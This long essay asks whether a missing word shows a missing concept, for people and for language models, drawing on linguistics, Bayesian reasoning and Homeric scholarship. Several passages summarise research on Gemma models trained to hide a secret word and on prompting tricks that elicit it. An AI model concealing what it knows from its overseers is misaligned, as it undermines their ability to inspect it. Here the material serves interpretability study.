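# Inferring what concepts a model has from the words it does or does not use

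## Words, concepts and the ways a word can be missing

People often judge what someone can think by the words that person uses. If a language has no word for a thing, or a speaker never says the word, people may conclude that the concept is missing too. Linguists, psychologists and philosophers have argued over this inference since at least 1929, when the American linguist Edward Sapir claimed that speakers are "very much at the mercy" of their languages. The same question now comes up for large language models, AI systems that people judge mostly by the text they write. In both cases the dispute is about a conceptual repertoire, meaning all the concepts a speaker or system has, whether or not it expresses them.

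In a typical human case from December 2008, John Heck, who ran an EU-funded anticorruption project in Sofia, told a reporter, "Integrity – if you look in the Bulgarian dictionary, you won't find the term." He was commenting on how deep corruption ran in the country. The linguist Mark Liberman replied in Language Log's *No word for integrity?* that he knew no Bulgarian but had found five translations in an online dictionary, the best of which seemed to be *chestnost* (honesty, probity). Several readers objected that Heck was using a figure of speech. Perhaps he was, but Liberman had collected many similar remarks by people who clearly meant them literally.

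In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B model to play a game like Taboo. Each copy learned to give hints about one secret common noun, such as "smile", without ever writing it. When the researchers asked the copies directly for the word, they got it 0% of the time. When they passed the hints to a second model, it guessed the secret within ten tries for 95% of the copies. Someone who saw only the answers to the direct questions might wrongly conclude that the model lacked the word, and perhaps the concept too.

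Written out, the inference is short:

1. The speaker has no word for C, or never uses it.
2. A speaker with the concept C would have the word and use it.
3. So the speaker lacks the concept C.

The logic is fine, so any fault must lie in a premise. Heck's version fails at the first, since Bulgarian has the word. The Taboo models satisfy the first premise and break the second. Mark Post, in *Why we struggle to translate words when we don't experience the concept*, compresses the argument to "The missing word implies a missing concept", which he gives as a consequence of linguistic determinism, the doctrine that a language limits what its speakers can think. (He does not accept the strong form himself.)

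People who use the argument seldom defend the second premise. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that the Hopi of Arizona think about time differently from Europeans. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, object that he had no direct evidence of Hopi thought. He inferred how the Hopi think from how they talk, which assumes the link he needed to show. The Hopi also keep calendar strings and sun dials, which are evidence about their thought that doesn't depend on vocabulary. The second premise holds in some circumstances and fails in others, so a missing word can at most make a missing concept more probable.

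### What a concept lets its owner do

A concept, as used here, is a mental or computational representation that lets a system tell cases apart, draw inferences about them and act on the difference. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. Margolis and Laurence describe three camps, which take them to be mental representations, abilities, or abstract meanings. On the abilities view, having the concept CAT might amount to being able to discriminate cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. The definition above treats a concept as a representation, as the first camp does, but identifies it by the abilities the second camp emphasises. Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *The Scope of the Conceptual*, review many proposed criteria for having a concept and find none that the field accepts. It is therefore safer to assess each mark of a concept separately. The five that matter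 here are whether the system can tell cases apart, generalise to new cases, draw inferences, use the concept to guide action, and report it.

English has no single word for a mother's brother, since "uncle" can mean a brother of either parent. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (2022) lists three words in Northern Sami, a language of northern Scandinavia: *eanu* for a mother's brother and two others for a father's elder and younger brothers. Old English also had separate words, *eam* for a mother's brother and *fædera* for a father's, according to Dead Language Society's *Never trust your father's brother*. The Middle English Dictionary's entry *uncle n* records the French loan "uncle" for a brother of either parent from about 1300. English families presumably still knew which side an uncle came from after adopting the word.

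An English speaker today has all five marks of the concept "mother's brother". She can say which of her uncles is her mother's brother, and she can do the same for a family she met an hour ago. She can infer that he and her mother normally have the same parents. If she wants to know what her maternal grandmother died of, she asks him rather than her father's brother. She can also report the distinction, using the phrase "my mother's brother". Her four-year-old can tell Uncle Pete from Uncle Jim, runs to one and hides from the other, and can say "uncle", but does not yet understand that either man is anybody's brother.

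Something can show one mark of having a concept without showing the others. The philosopher Robert Brandom compares animal minds to a thermometer, which responds reliably to temperature but infers nothing from it. Laurence and Margolis think he underrates animals. They cite an experiment in which western scrub jays woke up in one of two compartments over six days, and only one of the compartments ever had breakfast in it. When the birds were given food in the evening and could choose where to hide it, they put more in the compartment that never had breakfast. In another study they cite, baboons represent one another by kinship and by rank. None of these animals can report anything in words, so reporting is a poor test of having a concept when used alone.

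Researchers have begun to test language models for the separate marks as well. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) tests generalising by giving models four examples of a category and measuring how the probability of other words changes. The probability of words in the category rises more than that of words outside it. Most of the categories were familiar, so the result may not extend to categories made up on the spot. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) tests inference by stating two relationships among three entities, such as members of a family tree, and asking about a relationship that follows from them. The larger of the 11 models answered reliably in most of the 14 settings, including with names they had not seen before.

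Definitions in this technical literature vary, and some make what counts as a concept depend partly on words. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept as a hidden variable whose values match attributes people can interpret, such as tense or sentiment, which by definition excludes any concept that people cannot interpret. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) defines a concept as a compact rule for recognising or producing many instances. This is close to the marks above, but the paper's prompt also requires a name of at most three words. "Mother's brother" meets that limit, but the Chinese *tiáowèipǐn*, roughly "ingredients used to season food", would need a shorter English name than it has.

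### How well a phrase replaces a word

*Gaps in the Lexicon Restrict Communication* (Rissman, Liu and Lupyan, 2023) measures how a missing word affects communication. A concept is lexicalised in a language when a single established word or fixed phrase expresses it. The study used ten categories that English lexicalises and Chinese does not, such as "beverages", which includes both wine and coffee. It used another ten that Chinese lexicalises and English does not, such as *tiáowèipǐn*, which includes pepper, sugar and soy sauce. One participant saw a grid of nine nouns with three from a category highlighted, and wrote a clue. Another participant saw the grid without the highlighting and picked the words that fitted the clue.

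Guessers found 87 to 88% of the target words when their language had a word for the category, and 82 to 83% when it did not, so phrases were almost as effective as a word. The whole advantage came from clues that used the conventional word, and clue-writers who had the word used it, unmodified, only about a third of the time. Speakers of both languages also rated how similar the items were to one another, and having the word made no measurable difference to their ratings. On this evidence, lacking a word hinders communication a little but leaves the way people group the items much the same, at least for household categories that both populations know well.

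A language could hardly have a single word for most of what people think about. Malt and Majid (2013) point out in *How thought is mapped into words* that the eye can discriminate millions of hues. No language names more than a small fraction of them, so speakers describe the rest with phrases like "deep cornflower blue" or "blue like the stone in your ring".

### Three ways for a person to lack a word

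Lexical absence is the lack of a word, while conceptual absence is the inability to represent or use a distinction, even without a word for it. Much confusion comes from treating lexical absence as a single condition. In *No word for X*, Arnold Zwicky gives three reasons why people resort to "thingy": no common expression exists, the speaker never learned the expression, or the speaker knows it but cannot recall it at that moment.

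Linguists call the lack of a common expression for something a lexical gap, but they disagree about what counts. By a strict standard, only a word that cannot be divided into smaller meaningful parts fills a gap. Zwicky would accept any "ordinary-language fixed expression of some currency". *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* counts a gap in English for "niece or nephew" despite the word "nibling", because only specialists know it. The linguist D. A. Cruse, quoted on the Japanese blog hellog (2022), adds a more important condition, that the thing itself must not be foreign to the culture. Calling something a lexical gap in his sense assumes that the speakers have the concept, so the gap cannot be used to show that they lack it.

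A speaker may never have learned a word that their language has. English has "aglet" for the tip of a shoelace, but most English speakers don't know it. In *A word for it*, Zwicky (2009) sets the word beside a comic-strip character's phrase "little plastic shoelace thingy", which gets the idea across without it.

A speaker may also know a word but not use it, because of failing memory, tact, habit or a lack of occasion. A niece may say "Uncle Pete" for thirty years and never call him her mother's brother. That phrase would be missing from a transcript of everything she said to him, but a reader could not infer from its absence whether she understands how the family is related.

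### How a language model produces a word

The same distinctions apply to models, but they depend on how a model processes text. A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that may be whole words or fragments of words, from a list that its developers fix before training. For each token the model has an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned in training. These numbers pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recalculates them using the text so far. The list of numbers at one layer and one position in the text is called an activation. Meta's Llama-3-8B, one of the models in *What are They Thinking?* (2026), has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. The model uses the final activation to calculate a probability for every token in the fixed list. A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

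A word can therefore be active inside a model without appearing in its output. Cywiński and colleagues applied the last step early, to the middle layers, to get word probabilities there. In the copy whose secret was "smile", the probability of that word rose sharply around layers 30 to 37, but the copy wrote something else.

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A model that has had only this stage is usually called a base model, as in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026). Post-training then shapes how the model answers people, partly by rewarding some answers over others, and it can change how often a word appears for reasons that have little to do with what the model can represent. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*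 (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025. The company traced this to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company gave the model's coding version a written instruction not to mention goblins. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction also banned raccoons, trolls and pigeons. Someone who read only the coding transcripts might have found no goblins, even though the model had a strong tendency to mention them.

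A word can be missing from a model in several ways. It may have no single token, which matters very little because models routinely build words from several tokens. It may be absent from the training text, which is the closest parallel to a person never having learned the word, though the text may still describe the same thing in phrases. A word can also be missing from one set of training text and present in another. The secret words were missing from the data that Cywiński and colleagues used for the game, but one of them, "smile", surely appeared many times in Gemma's pretraining text. Finally, a word may be absent from a sample of outputs, which depends on the prompts, any standing instructions and the number of answers collected.

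The Taboo models show that training can stop a model from producing a word, even when someone asks for it, while the model still gives good hints about the word. Of all the ways a word can be missing, this one looks most like evidence that the model lacks the concept. Less contrived cases are harder to interpret. *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026) tests whether models use culturally specific kinship terms in messages written in a family role, when the prompt states the relationship outright. A model that writes "uncle" instead of the specific term may have trouble with the word or with the relationship, and the earlier studies the paper reviews suggest that both happen.

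### When the word is there and the concept may not be

The converse inference is that a speaker who uses a word correctly has the concept. This is usually reasonable with people, and Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. People misunderstand things in a small number of systematic ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the misunderstanding.

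The formal version treats an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), with *f*\* as the correct one. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation agreeing with *f*\* on those questions agrees with it everywhere, so an examiner can test a person's understanding with those questions alone. The same test works for models if the ways a model can misread a concept are the same as the ways a person can, and nothing in next-token training ensures that. For example, definitions of a sonnet recur in text in nearly the same words, so a model can learn to reproduce one from the wording alone, whereas a child who learns "uncle" usually knows some uncles to connect the word to.

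Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed 40% of the tasks that asked it to produce an example and 40% of those that asked it to edit one. It was also wrong a little over a quarter of the time when judging whether a given example fitted the concept, a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write one, and then recognised that its lines did not rhyme.

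The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The framework is also strict with models, since a single wrong answer after a correct definition counts as a failure of understanding. Yet it assumes that a person who passes the keystone questions understands the concept perfectly, which few teachers would accept. The models did better than chance at judging examples, so they had some part of the concepts the words stand for.

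## When a missing word is evidence of a missing concept

A missing word is good evidence of a missing concept if a speaker who had the concept would almost certainly have used the word. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns this into arithmetic. Let C be the hypothesis that a system has the concept, and let "silence" mean that the word is absent from a particular set of the system's outputs. The odds on C after silence equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

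P(silence | C) ÷ P(silence | not C)

The bar means "given". When the ratio is near 1, silence is almost no evidence either way, because systems with the concept would be silent about as often as systems without it. When the ratio is near 0, silence is strong evidence that the system lacks the concept. A system without the concept would nearly always be silent, so the ratio depends mostly on how likely a system with the concept is to be silent.

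### What makes silence unlikely

Someone who has a concept uses the word for it in a given output only if an occasion comes up, the word comes out in preference to a phrase, and no habit or incentive holds it back. Write *o* for the probability of an occasion, *e* for the probability of choosing this word and managing to produce it, and *a* for the probability that nothing then suppresses it. The rate of use is *r* = *o* × *e* × *a*. If the outputs are independent of one another, the probability of silence across *n* of them is

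P(silence | C) = (1 − *r*)ⁿ

This is small only when *n* × *r* is well above 1. A single low factor keeps *r* low, however high the others are.

Opportunity, *o*, depends on the sample. Ten thousand recipes contain hardly any occasions to mention a mother's brother, and adding ten thousand more would barely help. Sometimes a whole population has no occasion to use a word. In *Science and Linguistics*, Whorf (1940) imagined people who could see only blue. Their language would have words for light and dark but none for blue, because they would see no other color to contrast with it. Whorf thought they could hardly form the idea of seeing only blue either, and he was probably right. But the reason would be their eyesight, and if an eye test had already shown that, the missing word would add no further evidence.

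Expressibility, *e*, can be low even for people who know the word. In Rissman and colleagues' guessing game, clue-writers usually did not write the conventional word on its own. People can also know a word but fail to recall it. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, they can often give the word's meaning and even its first letter, and hearing its first sound often helps them recall it.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tried a similar cue on 16 open models answering factual questions from memory. They gave each model the first token of the correct answer and let it finish. Where the correct answer had at least two tokens, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token made the answers worse, and so did a plausible but wrong one in checks on Llama-3.1. Because the cue gives away part of the answer, a corrected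 error need not mean that the model already had the fact. However, the models could also solve most of those questions without the cue when they reasoned before answering, so for many of these errors the trouble was in starting the answer.

The factor *a* covers tact, taboos, instructions and the effects of training. It needs separate treatment because a habit often affects every output.

### A worked example

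Suppose an observer starts with a prior of 0.5 that a system has a concept, then reads 100 outputs without finding the word for it. We assume for now that a system without the concept would never use the word.

Suppose that a system with the concept would have occasion to use the word in 6% of its outputs and would use it in a third of those. Then *r*, the probability that an output contains the word, is 2%, and the probability that 100 outputs all lack it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. If the word is absent from all 100, the probability that the system has the concept falls from 50% to 0.13/(0.13 + 1), or about 12%. Now suppose that the occasion arises in only 0.15% of outputs, so *r* is 0.05%. The probability that all 100 outputs lack the word is then about 0.95, and their absence lowers the probability that the system has the concept only to about 49%.

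The calculation changes if there is also a 30% chance that training has taught the system never to write the word, as it did with the Taboo models. Such training blocks the word in all the outputs or in none of them, so it cannot be included as another factor in *r*. In the 2% case, the probability of silence becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.39, and the probability of the concept is about 28%. As the sample grows, 0.98ⁿ shrinks towards zero but the 0.3 stays, so the probability of the concept falls towards 0.3/1.3, about 23%, but never below it.

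| How a system with the concept behaves | Probability of the concept after 100 silent outputs | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the word in 2% of outputs | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Uses it in 0.05% | 49% | 38% | 0.7% |
| 2%, with a 30% chance of a complete block | 28% | 23% | 23% |
| 0.05%, with a 30% chance of a complete block | 49% | 42% | 23% |

A system that randomly omitted the word 30% of the time it would otherwise have used it would be much easier to judge. The word would appear in 1.4% of its outputs instead of 2%, and the probability that it has the concept would fall to about 20% after 100 outputs without the word and continue towards zero with more.

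An observer who suspects that a model is completely blocked from saying a word will learn more by changing how they prompt the model than by collecting more outputs the same way. Cywiński and colleagues wrote the start of a Taboo model's reply ("My secret word is...") and let the model continue. With no prior conversation, 15% of the copies produced the secret word within ten tries, and after three turns of the game, 70% did. An observer can also test for the concept in outputs that the habit of avoiding the word doesn't affect. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes such a test on a later set of Taboo models. The researchers asked each model for a hint about a word it was thinking of, collected 1,000 hints, and had GPT-4 score how clearly each one pointed to the secret word. For comparison, they also scored hints from an ordinary copy of Gemma that had the word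 in its prompt.

The assumption that a system without the concept never uses the word can also fail, since a model may repeat a memorised definition. Suppose a system with the concept uses the word in 2% of outputs and a system without it uses the word in 1%. Starting from a 50% probability that the system has the concept, 100 outputs without the word lower it to about 27%. They would lower it to about 12% if systems without the concept never used the word. If both systems would use the word equally often, its absence is not evidence.

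### When nobody knows the rate of use

The example took the rate of use as given, but in practice it is usually a guess. From the same 100 outputs, an observer who guesses 2% would put the probability that the model has the concept at 12%, while one who guesses 0.05% would put it at 49%. Someone who thinks the two rates equally likely should put it at about 35%.

Silence is some evidence of absence whenever the likelihood ratio is below 1, so the statisticians' slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is literally false. The philosopher Elliott Sober reads it charitably, as a claim that absence is usually weak evidence. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, suggests that absence is typically not objective evidence, meaning evidence that rests on objective likelihoods. His reading suits missing words well, because the two observers above agree about the outputs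 and the arithmetic but have no objective figure for the rate that would settle their dispute.

Treating every rate of use from 0 to 100% as equally likely makes us far too confident that the concept is missing. It implies that anyone who has the concept "mother's brother" has an even chance of mentioning a mother's brother in more than half of what they write. Under this assumption, a model that has the concept has a 1/(*n* + 1) probability of never using the word in *n* outputs, and after 100 outputs without the word, the probability that it has the concept is 1%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for people who want to assume little, gives 5%, which is also far too low. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when the count is zero, and they recommend using whatever is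 known. For a missing word, the most useful thing to know is how often speakers who certainly have the concept use the word in the same setting.

The "rule of three" doesn't require a prior, but it answers a different question, which is how high an event's rate could plausibly be if the event has not happened in *n* trials. One can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3/*n*. At that rate, *n* trials would have about a 5% chance of producing no events. Setting (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

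For 100 outputs without the word, the rule puts the rate of use below 3%. A system that has the concept could still use the word in 2% of outputs, in 0.05%, or, if the word is completely blocked, never. Excluding a rate of 0.05% would take about 6,000 outputs without the word. The rule bounds how often the system uses the word on prompts like those in the sample. To infer whether the system has the concept, the observer also has to estimate how often a system with the concept would use the word.

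### What theories of concepts predict

How likely a whole language is to lack a word for a concept its speakers have depends on how concepts and words are related. Philosophers and psychologists have described that relation in very different ways.

Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people think in an inner code, separate from any public language such as English. In *The mapping between the mental and the public lexicon*, Sperber and Wilson (1998) describe his view that most words stand for single concepts in this code and few stand for definitions. For example, "kill" is no harder to understand than "die", although its definition would be something like "cause to die". Fodor concluded that the inner code closely resembles the public language, with roughly one concept per word. If he is right, people can have a concept before they have a word for it, but it would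 be odd for a language to continue to lack a word for something its speakers often discuss. A missing word would then be modest evidence of a missing concept, at least for things people have reason to talk about.

Sperber and Wilson also believe in an inner code but think it contains "many times more concepts" than the language has words. In their example, Peter asks Mary whether she wants to go to the cinema, and she replies, "I'm tired." Peter understands that she means tired enough not to want to go, a kind and degree of tiredness that English has no word for. Most such meanings last no longer than the conversation, but if Mary comes to recognise that sort of tiredness again and knows what to expect from it, she has a stable concept without a word for it. Similarly, someone may recognise a friend's mood, and know how it will affect them both, without being able to name or describe it.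 A critic could reply that people remember only the whole situation, with the ordinary concept of tiredness in it. Sperber and Wilson answer that people recognise the mood long after forgetting most of the circumstances in which they first encountered it, though they admit that this is not conclusive.

They also argue from how fast words and concepts accumulate. A new word has to spread through a community, and perhaps fewer than a dozen a year become established in a typical one. A person can form a new concept alone, perhaps a few times a day, or around a thousand a year. They are guessing at both numbers, but the ratio would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred for words to keep up with concepts. On this view almost every concept lacks a word, so a missing word is very weak evidence of a missing concept.

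Whorf called grammar the shaper of ideas and wrote that "we dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages." He reported that Hopi has no real equivalent of "speed" or "rapid", and inferred that a physics built on Hopi lines would do without the concept of rate. If language supplies concepts, a gap in the language is strong evidence of a gap in thought. But some of his own examples suggest that a single word matters fairly little. By his account, Hopi uses one noun for everything that flies except birds, including insects, aeroplanes and aviators, and speakers have no difficulty with this because the situation makes clear which is meant. A speaker who treats an insect and an aviator differently can tell them apart, even though the noun is the same. Whorf was also mainly concerned with grammar, which speakers follow without noticing, and a missing noun is poor evidence about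 grammar.

The British philosopher Michael Dummett had a different reason for thinking that thought depends on language. He held that philosophers can explain thought only by first explaining language, and he credited animals with only "proto-thoughts", which they cannot detach from what they are doing at the moment. His position has much larger consequences for a creature with no language than for a speaker who lacks one word and can make up a phrase.

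In Carey's (2011) account, *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, a summary of her book on how children acquire concepts, whether a missing word is evidence of a missing concept depends on the concept. She argues that infants represent objects, agents and approximate numbers before they can speak, so lacking a word for "object" should not be taken as evidence that people lack the concept. Learning a word may still make such a concept easier to use, which she calls a weak effect of language on thought. In other cases, language helps create a concept that the child could not have had before, which she calls a strong effect.

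Her main example is exact number. Before they can count, children can keep track of three or four separate things and can roughly compare larger collections, but neither ability lets them tell 10 from 11. Middle-class American children learn to recite the number words shortly after they turn two, but take another year and a half or two years to work out what counting is for. At first a child knows what "one" means but takes "two", "five" and "eight" all to mean "some". Seven to nine months later the child works out "two", then "three" and "four". Children at a given stage reach the same limit on many different tasks, which is better evidence that they lack the concept than failure on any one task would be.

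In Carey's account, a child first memorises a list of words and then builds the concept on them. Carey (2004) calls this process bootstrapping in *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, and compares it to the way mathematicians extended "number" from the positive integers to zero, fractions and negative numbers. Her theory predicts that people without counting words or other symbols for exact numbers will lack the concept of exactly eleven, and researchers have tested this with adults whose languages have no such words. Hers is the most useful of these theories for judging a particular missing word, because it identifies which concepts should depend on words and why.

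These theories disagree about people who do not have the word. They hardly apply to a niece who knows the phrase "mother's brother" but never uses it, or to a model that leaves a word out of a hundred answers after training on millions of uses of it. In those cases, the observer needs to know the rate of use and the chance that something blocked the word.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the terms competence, for what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, for what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Psychologists apply the same distinction to other abilities. Carey uses it to explain why success at a task is better evidence that a child has an ability than failure is that she lacks it. A child who succeeds probably has all the abilities the task requires, but a child who fails may lack either the one the experimenter is interested in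 or another.

Babies between 7 and 12 months old often keep reaching for a toy where they found it before, even after watching someone hide it in a new place. Carey attributes this error at least partly to immature executive function, the control they need to stop themselves from repeating a familiar reach. The error therefore doesn't by itself show that they don't understand where the toy is.

A missing word may mean that a model lacks the concept, or only that it failed to recall the word. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often such failures mislead, though for facts rather than concepts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, they tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asking it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They checked whether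 it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse. A model might know, for instance, that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

The strongest models in the study, from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, yet without reasoning first they could not recall 25 to 33% of them. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because a model got credit for storing a fact if it passed either of two tests, but for recalling it only if it passed all four. Two other results are harder to explain by the scoring. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Models also did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer themselves, but not when they picked it from a list.

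*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can repeatedly fail to produce an answer it appears to know. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from each of three open models. They also trained a probe, a small classifier, to judge from a model's activations whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. By the rule of three, the model gives that answer less than 0.3% of the time, so someone who saw only its outputs would naturally conclude that it did not know the answer. The effect varied between models. Measured over all the answers, the probe detected 57% more knowledge in Gemma than the best method based on output probabilities, but only 14% more in Llama. The finding also depends on accepting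 the probe's ranking as something the model knows, and the probe had itself been trained on about 2,000 other questions to recognize correct answers.

Any failure can be explained away by claiming hidden competence, so the claim needs its own evidence. Carey names the ability responsible for the failure and gives independent reasons to think it is immature. Someone who believes that a model has a concept despite not using the word should likewise name the obstacle, such as a trained habit or difficulty producing the word's first token, and predict what the model will do once it is removed. If the model still fails when given the first token, a different prompt and time to reason, that explanation becomes much less plausible.

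### Morgan's canon and the opposite error

The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan worried that observers credit animals with too much, so in 1894 he proposed that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, observes that the rule still significantly influences research on animal minds despite a series of critiques.

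Morgan based his canon on more than a taste for simple explanations. Clatterbuck and Sober trace his argument to two beliefs: that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces the behaviour, the behaviour gives no reason to think that a higher one evolved. The argument does not transfer easily to language models. They acquire their abilities in training rather than by natural selection, and those abilities are hard to rank from lower to higher, since a model can explain a rhyme scheme that it fails to write.

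The canon is also a rule for explaining what an animal does, so it gives no reason to deny a concept to a system merely because the system has not used the word. It applies when a model does use the word, and is then a useful check if testers do not follow it too strictly. Memorised wording could explain a correct definition of a sonnet, but it could not easily explain how a model sorted fifty newly written poems into sonnets and others without a mistake. Counting the lines might explain that, so the tester should include some fourteen-line poems that are not sonnets.

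## Arguments from dictionaries and old texts

Scholars who find a word missing from an old text cannot ask its author about it. They have to estimate, from the text and whatever else survives, how often the author would have used the word if he had the concept. Scholars have been making such estimates about Homer for more than 160 years.

### Homer's colours

William Gladstone, later the British prime minister, began the argument in 1858 with *Studies on Homer and the Homeric Age*. In Homer's nearly 28,000 lines of verse, he found the Greek word for black about 170 times and the word for white about 100 times, but the word for red only 13 times and nothing that clearly meant blue. Homer also used some colour words oddly. In *Gladstone as linguist*, Sampson (2013) lists blood, a dark cloud, the disturbed sea and a rainbow among the things Homer calls *porphyreos*, which in later Greek meant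 roughly purple or dark red. Gladstone concluded that Homer's colour words described mainly light and darkness, and hue only vaguely.

Gladstone claimed that the early Greeks lacked certain concepts, not that they were colour-blind. Sampson shows that many people, most recently the linguist Guy Deutscher, have misread him on this point. Gladstone expressly rejected the idea of a defect in Homer's eyes, and thought that whole peoples learn to pick out colours much as a painter does. Sampson compares this to viewing a landscape with a geologist, who sees a row of drumlins (low hills shaped by a glacier) where Sampson sees only hills. Sampson's eyesight is as good as the geologist's, but he has never learned to recognise a drumlin. A test of the Greeks' eyesight therefore could not have settled whether Gladstone was right.

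Others did make claims about eyesight. *Development of Color Sense*, a nineteenth-century essay by Finck reposted in 2022, summarises a lecture that the German philologist Lazarus Geiger gave in Frankfurt in 1867. Geiger had found the same gaps in the Vedas, the Bible, the Koran and the Norse Edda, and he believed that the human colour sense had developed along the spectrum, starting from red. Hugo Magnus, an ophthalmologist, took up the idea in 1877. He treats the change as physical in some passages but compares it to learning to appreciate music in others. The writer Grant Allen objected in 1879 that a new sense could not evolve in three thousand years. He was right, and Egyptian workshops had already been making a blue pigment for well over a thousand years before Homer.

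Magnus then tested living people by sending colour samples and a questionnaire to missionaries, traders and officials abroad. In 1880 he reported that people whose languages had few colour words could still tell the colours apart.

In 1898 a Cambridge expedition took better equipment to the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea. Anthropology Now's *The Tintometer, Anthropology and the Science of Color* describes one instrument, which held numbered slips of graded tint for comparing the islanders' colour perception with the researchers' own. W. H. R. Rivers reported in 1901 that the people of Murray Island were somewhat insensitive to blue compared with Europeans. Deutscher rejects this finding. Sampson thinks Rivers may have been right despite his methods, because later studies found that pigment in the eye reduces sensitivity to blue in some populations. Even so, someone who needs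 a slightly stronger tint to notice blue can still see it. The difference might help explain why so many languages lack a word for blue, but it is far too small to show that their speakers cannot tell blue from other colours.

In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Brent Berlin and Paul Kay asked speakers of 20 languages to mark the best example and the limits of each basic colour word on a chart of 329 colours. A basic word is a single, general and familiar one, such as "red" but not "crimson" or "blond". With written reports on 78 more languages, they argued that languages acquire these words in a nearly fixed order: black and white, then red, then green and yellow, then blue, then brown and the rest. The order looks a lot like Geiger's, but for Berlin and Kay it was a history of vocabulary. Their evidence was thinner than the chart suggests, since most of the speakers lived around San Francisco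 and also spoke English, and a later survey of 110 unwritten languages found more exceptions. Still, it makes Homer's missing blue look ordinary. Many living languages have no separate word for blue, and their speakers see it perfectly well. (Whether a separate word makes people slightly quicker to tell shades apart is another matter, which experimenters have tested with the two Russian words for blue.)

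None of this explains why Homer calls the sky starry, bronze and iron but never blue. Part of the answer is genre. The American scholar Milman Parry showed around 1930 that the epic poets relied on stock phrases that fitted the metre, so a poet mentioning the sea mid-line had a few ready-made adjectives to choose from. Another part may be what Homer's colour words meant. *Colour as Synaesthetic Experience in Antiquity* describes the view that ancient colour words picked out brightness, saturation and texture, or even movement and smell, more than hue. If so, *porphyreos* may name a quality that blood and a rough sea share and that English has no word for.

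### A body in pieces

In *The Discovery of the Mind* (1946), the German classicist Bruno Snell inferred from Homer's vocabulary that Homer's Greeks did not think of the body as a unit, or of themselves as single agents who make their own decisions. Homer uses *sōma*, the later Greek word for a body, only for a corpse. For the living body he writes of limbs, skin or build. He also divides the mind into *thymos*, the source of emotion and impulse; *noos*, which perceives and plans; and *psychē*, which does little except leave at death.

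Snell had better evidence than Gladstone in one respect. Homer's warriors wound and kill one another, so the poet had thousands of occasions to use a general word for the living body. Its absence probably means that epic Greek had no such word in common use. Snell's inference from the missing word to a missing concept is weaker. Bernard Williams replied in *Shame and Necessity* (1993) that Homer treats people as wholes throughout. They have names, wonder what to do, reach a conclusion and act on it. According to Williams, they lack a later philosophical theory of the soul, which Snell had mistaken for the idea of a person.

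Williams makes a similar point about intention. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus leaves a storeroom door open and his enemies get the weapons inside. He plainly didn't mean to arm them, but he tells his father that the mistake was his alone. To follow the scene, a reader has to distinguish what someone does on purpose from what he does by accident, and Homer draws that distinction without a noun for "intention".

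### Hopi time

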